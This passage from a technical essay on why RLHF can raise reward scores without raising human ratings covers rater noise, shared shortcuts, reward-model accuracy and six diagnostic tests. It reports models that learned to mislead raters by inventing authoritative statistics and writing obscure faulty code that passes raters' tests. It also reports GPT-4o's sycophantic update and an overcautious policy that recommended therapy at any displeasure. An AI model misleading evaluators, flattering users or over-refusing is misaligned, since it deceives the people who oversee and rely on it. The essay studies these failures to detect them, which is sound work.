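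People who first called an answer "much better" repeated their choice 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those who called it "slightly better". The same formula gives an $f$ of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. Raters comparing a policy with its own reference model probably have many slight preferences, so random reversals may hide more of the gain there than in a comparison of unrelated models.

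Even so, they can't explain Branwen's result. If he reversed his preference 20% of the time, correcting for that would raise the upper end of his interval only from 51% to 52%.

Random reversals also don't necessarily make the ratings diverge from the reward score. A reward model trained on equally inconsistent labels learns to predict the 56% that the raters will produce, rather than 60%. A gap appears if the raters are less consistent than the labellers were, or if the labels are so noisy that the reward model learns little from them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested an extreme version of the second case by reversing a random half of the labels, which left them with no information. The resulting reward model's scores still rose steadily under best-of-n, but the selected answers did not improve according to a reward model trained on the intact labels.

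### A shortcut that raters share

Errors that labellers share are more serious, because they can lead labellers to prefer a worse model. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policy mostly copied sentences from the source, and labellers preferred its summaries even to human-written ones. The team also trained a second policy to imitate human summaries before giving it the same reinforcement learning. This policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles, and had better ROUGE scores. Labellers still preferred the first policy on 80% of the Reddit posts and 74% of the news articles.

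That preference was partly justified. The researchers judged only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries from the second policy accurate, against 26 of 30 from the copying one. Accuracy is a less convincing reason for preferring copied sentences to human-written summaries, though the team didn't check the accuracy of the human summaries, which may have been poor. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers relied on a quick check for copying, and concluded that they were judging something other than the quality the team wanted the model to learn.

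If so, raters could have preferred a policy that copied over one that learned to write good summaries in its own words. The low agreement between researchers and labellers on summaries fits this explanation, although those comparisons used only the original model's outputs.

### More approval, no more correct answers

A shared shortcut is easier to demonstrate when each output is either right or wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run their own tests. Each evaluation covered 250 questions,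 and raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

For the passage questions, the team trained one policy with a general reward model, trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who mostly wrote simple tests in a pilot study.

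| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing authoritative-sounding statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't trying less hard.

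The passage task was very hard for the raters, however. They had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which is more than 1,200 words a minute, and they were wrong about 41–43% of the time even before RLHF.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) also raise a serious objection to how the language models were trained. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages, so neither could reliably reward a correct answer, and the language models could learn almost nothing except how to argue persuasively. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters can't check long texts either.

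Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward case with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They ran no new human study and didn't retrain the programming model, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

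Despite these faults, Wen and colleagues' raters did approve more outputs, even though the outputs were no more correct. But the faults make the passage experiments weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence, because most of the problems were complete.

### A real gain that raters miss

The opposite error can produce flat ratings from a successful training run. If a share $c$ of outputs is correct, and raters approve a share $h$ of the correct outputs and $w$ of the wrong ones, then

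$$\text{approval} = c\,h + (1-c)\,w.$$

Suppose $c$ is 50%, $h$ is 80% and $w$ is 50%. Approval is then 65%. Training raises $c$ to 60%, but the new answers are less well explained, so $h$ falls to 75%. Approval is still 65%. Even if $h$ had stayed at 80%, the ten-point gain in correctness would have raised approval by only three points.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for being correct, correctness on 160 of the questions rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model had learned to choose the right answer but not to argue for it, and many raters said they were unsure, which counted as not approving.

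None of the three explanations fits that result well. The reward was right, the model had improved at what the developers wanted, and more ratings from the same people would have shown the same small change in approval. A developer who saw only the reward and the approval rate could easily have blamed the reward.

Ratings on an absolute scale can also hide a gain if raters' standards shift. In an early version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10 and found that the scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing outputs. Raters who get used to better summaries may give a 7 to one they would earlier have given an 8. Average scores collected weeks apart could then stay flat while quality rises. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this because the rater sees both models' outputs at once.

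### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

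Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward agreement in the moment, they will do so in both training and the test. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company hasn't published the test figures, and it made several changes at once, so it's unclear from its account how much the user ratings contributed.

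*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both for hypothetical situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model more. A little added flattery could therefore offset a real loss of quality in the ratings, or make a worse model look better. Length, bold text and lists may have the same effect.

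### Which remedies work?

Careless votes can change a ranking even when they favour no model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved five places. Screening removes careless raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 judgements for failed attention checks and other problems.

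Screening raters doesn't remove errors that careful people share. Wen and colleagues dismissed 10 of their 45 recruits for the passage task, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, but the remaining 35 were still misled. Screening may even reinforce a shared shortcut. The company that supplied labellers to Ziegler and colleagues tested new workers on examples where several trusted labellers had agreed. If the trusted labellers were rewarding copying, a newcomer who did the same would have passed.

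Filtering out raters who disagree with the rest is also risky when questions have no single right answer. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students clear criteria and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions. The students' agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More time evidently doesn't make people agree when they value different things, though it should help when the answer is in a text they haven't finished reading.

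Asking raters to explain their choices may discourage careless votes, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but the explanations are weak evidence that a choice was sound. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two chatbot answers and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked, and they missed the switch 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer's "specific and accurate information". Missing the switch doesn't mean they first chose carelessly, since the second page showed only one answer, but a fluent justification can't confirm which answer a person preferred.

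Experts can catch what ordinary raters miss. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another far more than their labellers did. Trained raters can come close to expert judgements. In *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team agreed with a more experienced group on an average of 91% of a test set. But both groups followed the same guidelines, so their agreement can't reveal a fault in the guidelines themselves.

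For factual claims, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared several methods directly. People and an AI model with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the team checked their verdicts against labels from high-quality raters:

| Who judged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
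| AI model | 87.7% |
| AI model, with people judging the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the search evidence | 91.3% |

The majority vote helped less than it would have if the raters had made independent mistakes. Five independent raters who are each right 75% of the time would reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. The raters therefore made many of the same mistakes, probably because some sentences were hard for everyone, and adding more raters of the same kind would not remove those mistakes.

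The combined method worked because, on the 280 sentences where the AI model was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the model 60%. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. When people saw the model's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much, while showing them only search results and quotations improved their judgement. With practice, people stopped benefiting even from this evidence, and the more leading kinds of help made their judgement worse.

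No reference label exists for whether a story is moving or a tune is pleasant. Ziegler and colleagues suggest making such judgements less ambiguous by asking people to describe what is wrong with each one instead of choosing the best output. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still recognise each other's complaints as real.

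## Which experiments tell the explanations apart?

Six tests can narrow down why ratings stayed flat. Enlarging the evaluation, comparing the policy's own outputs and trying best-of-n need no further training, so a team should do those before training again. Reading a few dozen outputs takes even less effort, and would catch a reversed reward or a collapse into repetition. All of these checks assume that raters can recognise a better output.

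### 1. Enlarge the evaluation

The team calculates the win rate that the reward scores predict, then collects enough human comparisons to detect it. If the predicted gain appears, the first evaluation was too small and nothing needs retraining. If the confidence interval for the measured win rate excludes the prediction, the problem is in the reward or the training.

The predicted improvement should be calculated from the same outputs that people rate. Bai and colleagues converted their reward scores into Elo, the chess rating scale, where a lead of one reward point equals 174 Elo points. Scores on held-out prompts predicted much larger improvements than crowdworkers' choices showed. But the crowdworkers had made those choices during their own live conversations with the models. When the team scored those conversations instead, a significant part of the gap disappeared. That part came from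 a difference in the prompts, so the reward model doesn't explain the whole gap.

### 2. Compare the trained model's own outputs

Next, people compare pairs of outputs from the trained policy, and the team counts how often the reward model scores the preferred output higher. Some loss of accuracy is normal because good outputs are hard to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons from their early models, 70% from models using best-of-n, and 67% from models trained with RLHF.

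To judge whether a drop is too large, the team needs two people's choices on some of the pairs. If two people agree on a fraction $a$ of them, no reward model can predict more than

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

of individual choices. A reward model far below this ceiling on the policy's outputs, but not on the reference model's, has probably learned too little about the new outputs. The team can check by refitting it on some of the new comparisons and testing it on the rest.

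*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this failure in a toy problem with a known reward. The reward model was accurate on the initial policy's outputs, but its accuracy fell quickly as training changed the policy, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the reward model with more weight on examples typical of the current policy let training reach almost the best possible result. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it probably couldn't be accurate on all outputs at once.

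The original labellers and the evaluation raters should both judge some of these pairs. If the reward model predicts the labellers' judgments well and the raters' badly, the two groups want different things, and more labels from the labellers won't help.

Comparing pairs of answers from one policy can't reveal a flaw that all its answers share. If training made every answer less accurate, the reward model might still rank those answers correctly against each other while scoring them all too high relative to the reference model's answers. An alignment tax would produce this pattern, but so would rewarding a useless feature that every answer now has.

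### 3. Try best-of-n with the same reward model

The team then applies best-of-n, which can't cause forgetting, to the reference model. If people prefer the selected outputs to the reference model's usual ones, but don't prefer the trained policy's outputs, the reward is good enough to pick better answers and something went wrong in training. If they prefer neither, the reward model is the most likely cause.

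The comparison is fair only if both methods optimise about equally hard. The obvious way to ensure this is to match their KL divergence, which is practical only for lightly trained policies. By the usual formula, best-of-n needs about 400 samples per prompt to reach a divergence of 5, and more than 3 million to reach 14. The formula can also overstate the true divergence, as the two-answer example in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows.

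Matching the two methods by average reward score takes fewer resources and is probably fairer, since people judged their summaries similar when matched this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Gao and colleagues also found the methods more alike on this basis, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in reward score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

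Several values of $n$ are worth trying, because best-of-n overoptimises too when $n$ is large and the reward model has errors (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, 2025). In Bai and colleagues' test, human ratings kept improving as $n$ rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64.

If human ratings rise with best-of-n but not with the trained policy, that doesn't prove an alignment tax. The optimiser may have moved the policy much further from the reference model than it needed to. In a sentiment task in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), PPO earned less reward than DPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Training can also lead the policy to produce outputs that the reference model almost never writes, so the reward model's errors on those outputs harm the policy but not best-of-n. Comparing the policy's own outputs should expose such errors.

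### 4. Refit the reward model on fewer labels

The team now fits reward models to a quarter, half and all of the labels, and optimises against each to the same predicted win rate. They can start with best-of-n sampling, which needs no policy training runs. Full training should follow, ideally with several random seeds.

The useful quantity is the gap $g$ between the predicted and the observed win rate. If the labels are too few, the gap should shrink as they increase, while a wrong reward or an alignment tax would leave it open. If the part due to sampling error halves whenever the labels quadruple, the gap that would remain with unlimited labels is about

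$$2\,g(\text{all}) - g(\text{quarter}).$$

This estimate is rough because, with 1,000 comparisons for each policy, its standard error is about 3.5 points without counting variation between runs. Quality can also rise very slowly with the number of labels, so a flat result over this range is only moderate evidence against a shortage of labels.

Training on smaller subsets tests whether the number of labels matters. To test whether it matters which outputs the labels cover, a team should hold the number fixed and vary the outputs. Bai and colleagues trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from their early models, and another with the same number of comparisons split evenly between early models, models using best-of-n and models trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

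#### The split-label test

A related test needs no new human judgements. Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each. They trained policies against one reward model and scored the outputs with both. The second reward model has no influence on the policy's training, so it shouldn't reward outputs that exploit mistakes peculiar to the first half of the labels.

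Call the real gain $Q$, the false gain from errors that both reward models share $B$, and the false gain from errors peculiar to the first one $E$. Then, roughly,

$$\text{rise in first score} = Q + B + E, \qquad \text{rise in second score} = Q + B.$$

The difference between the two scores is $E$, the part that more labels should reduce. Human ratings of the same policy give $Q$, and the second score minus $Q$ is $B$. The two reward models must use the same scale, and $E$ will be somewhat larger than in the original run because each is trained on only half the labels.

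In Bai and colleagues' main example, the two reward models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave the higher average score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones, across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

If the scores agree, $E$ is small, but $B$ may still be large. Both halves of the data come from the same labellers, who may favour long answers, and the two networks may misjudge the same unfamiliar outputs. Bai and colleagues call the experiments "not conclusive" for this reason. An alignment tax can also contribute to $B$, because both reward models may fail to detect the lost ability.

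### 5. Rate qualities separately

If a gain in one quality has cancelled a loss in another, separate ratings of accuracy, clarity and completeness should reveal both. Each quality should have its own raters, because someone who likes an answer overall may score it higher on every quality. Checking several qualities also makes it more likely that one will appear to change by chance, so the team needs stronger evidence for each.

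Bai and colleagues found an imbalance between helpfulness and harmlessness by examining the reward scores for each separately. Some of their earlier policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. One such policy had a harmlessness score near the top of the range in the comparison data, but an ordinary helpfulness score. The team concluded that training had overoptimised harmlessness and underoptimised helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts.

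A model can thus improve in one quality and get worse in another without forgetting. Bai and colleagues traced part of the problem to their labels. Crowdworkers had chosen the *more* harmful of two replies, so the model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

### 6. Vary the KL penalty and the pretraining mix

Finally, the team repeats training with stronger and weaker KL penalties. If the original run overoptimised, a policy that stayed closer to the reference model should win more comparisons. If no policy wins, however close it stayed to the reference model, the reward was probably misleading from the start. *Direct Preference Optimization* used target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO and measured each policy every 100 steps. A team with saved checkpoints can do much of this experiment without new runs.

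If mixing pretraining data into training restores a lost quality at about the same reward score, forgetting was a likely cause. A stronger KL penalty can't show this by itself, because it limits both overoptimisation and forgetting.

| Test | Too few evaluation ratings | Too few training labels | Wrong reward | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the evaluation | Predicted gain appears | Prediction fails | Prediction fails | Prediction fails |
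| Compare the policy's own outputs | Reward model stays accurate | Accuracy falls, then recovers with new labels | Reward model disagrees with raters, even with more labels of the same kind | Accurate within the policy's outputs, but not against the reference model's |
| Best-of-n | People prefer it | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | People prefer it |
| Refit on fewer labels | Little gap at full size | Gap shrinks as labels increase | Gap stays | Gap stays |
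| Split the labels | Scores mostly agree | Scores diverge | Scores can agree | Scores can agree |
| Rate qualities separately | Real but small gains | No stable pattern | More of what the reward favours, whether or not raters value it | Gain on the target, loss elsewhere |
| Vary the penalty and the mix | Gain at the original setting | Gain may appear closer to the reference model | Gain may appear closer to the reference model | Mix restores the lost quality |

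### Why not just check the reward model's accuracy?

Most teams already measure their reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set, and very low accuracy is a real warning. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against four reward models of about the same size. People compared the results with the preferred responses in a cleaned version of Anthropic's preference data:

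| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

The run with the Beaver reward model had the highest reward during training but produced the worst policy, while the run with Starling had the lowest reward and produced the best. This is less surprising given that raw scores from different reward models can't be compared. On one helpfulness test, Beaver was right only 25% of the time, so reversing its scores would have made it much more accurate.

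Accuracy is less useful for choosing among decent reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested 113 reward models on a new benchmark and used each to choose the best of 16 answers. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. But in PPO training with 17 of the reward models, those scoring anywhere from 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies.

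Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues reran those experiments with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap between base models persisted. They recommend applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own model rather than using the finished reward model.

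Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also found that a reward model's accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

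Accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to training, partly because the set usually contains other models' outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tested a reward model trained on a standard dataset. It was right on 76% of pairs from that dataset, but only 59% of pairs from the policy about to be trained. A reward model trained on that policy's own outputs was right on 63% of the standard pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs. It also separated the policy's outputs more widely and was a better guide for training. Across six reward models, accuracy on the standard test correlated negatively with the early gain in gold reward. The correlation was −0.51, but the exact figure means little because one of the six was an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and nearly equal scores.

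However, Wen, Lou and colleagues found that sampling test pairs from the initial model didn't consistently improve predictions. For PPO, testing on pairs of a very good and a middling response helped more, presumably because training moves the policy towards good responses. Using different prompts for the test and the policy made predictions worse.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some mistakes hardly matter and others help. If an output already scores below the policy's average, training usually makes it less common, so scoring it even lower does little harm. Scoring mediocre outputs too low can help, because a policy can get stuck on them when they are much more common than the best ones. In a simulation where the best output was worth 1, a common mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, training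 on the true reward stalled at the mediocre output. When that output was wrongly scored −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare outputs have little effect, but the limit on how common those outputs can be shrinks exponentially with the length of training. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore ruin a longer one. This is consistent with the earlier three-output example, where a rare output eventually took over.

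Shang and colleagues then trained four language models against 13 reward models each. A version of accuracy that ignores mistakes on below-average outputs usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation with that gain was below 0.4 for every version they tried, and sometimes negative.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. The team trained T5 models to answer factual questions and used three other reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness. I find this weak evidence for preferring moderate accuracy, because the scoring models were only 70 to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best reward models used in training. The team also selected the top results from many combinations of reward model and training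 length, which favours lucky runs.

### An invented run

In this invented example, a company trains a model to answer customers' questions about its products. The company has 8,000 labels, all on the reference model's answers. The policy reaches a KL divergence of 5, and the reward scores predict a 62% win rate. Raters prefer the policy's answers in 54 of 100 comparisons, which gives an interval of 44% to 64%.

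The team collects 1,000 new comparisons, and the policy wins 512. The interval is now 48% to 54%, so the predicted gain has not appeared, though a gain of up to four points is still possible.

It then collects labellers' comparisons of 400 pairs of the policy's answers. The reward model agrees with the labellers on 55% of these pairs, compared with 65% of pairs from the reference model. Labellers agree with one another on 62% of the policy's pairs, so an ideal reward model could agree with them on up to 74%. The evaluation raters agree with the labellers about as often as the labellers agree with one another, so the two groups seem to have the same preferences.

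Best-of-4 sampling from the reference model gives the same average reward score as the trained policy, but raters prefer the best-of-4 answers in 57% of 1,000 comparisons. Matching the policy's KL divergence from the reference model instead takes about 400 samples, and raters prefer those answers to the policy's 58% of the time. The reward model is evidently useful on answers the reference model would write, but training has moved the policy toward answers on which the reward model is not useful.

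Policies trained with a quarter, half and all of the labels have win rates of 49%, 50% and 51%, but the reward scores predict 62% for all three. The gap falls only from 13 points to 11, and the formula suggests that 9 would remain with unlimited labels. Differences between runs could easily hide a larger trend, so the team also splits the labels in half and trains a reward model on each half. For a policy trained against one of these models, the two predict win rates of 62% and 60%. Since they nearly agree, most of the false gain comes from errors they share.

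Separate groups then make 500 comparisons for each quality. The policy wins 58% of the comparisons on clarity, 50% on completeness and 44% on factual accuracy. The best-of-4 answers show no loss of accuracy. With pretraining data added, the policy still wins only 45% on accuracy. A stronger KL penalty, which holds the divergence to 2, raises the overall win rate to 55%.

Most likely, the policy learned to write clear, confident answers with wrong product details. The reference model rarely wrote such answers, so the labels contained little evidence against them. The team adds 2,000 comparisons of the policy's answers and refits the reward model. Its accuracy on the 400 test pairs rises from 55% to 66%. A new policy, trained from the reference model, wins 58% of 1,000 comparisons and no longer loses on factual accuracy.

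Two pairs of explanations remain hard to tell apart. One pair is a wrong reward and too little feedback. The original problem was too little feedback if comparisons of the policy's answers count as the same kind of label as those already collected, and a wrong reward if they don't, but the remedy is the same in both cases.

It is also unclear whether the first policy had forgotten product details or had merely learned to guess confidently. The pretraining data may not mention the company's products, so the policy may have forgotten the details even though that data didn't help. The new reward model could have corrected either problem by penalising wrong answers. The team could ask the first policy and the reference model the same short factual questions about the products, repeating each question many times. If the policy gives the right answer as often as the reference model, it hasn't forgotten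 the details.

If human ratings rise after training on the new labels, the gain could still be due to chance. With the 5-point variation between training runs assumed earlier, two runs of the same method would differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time. The team should repeat both the old and the new training with other random seeds before attributing the gain to the new labels.
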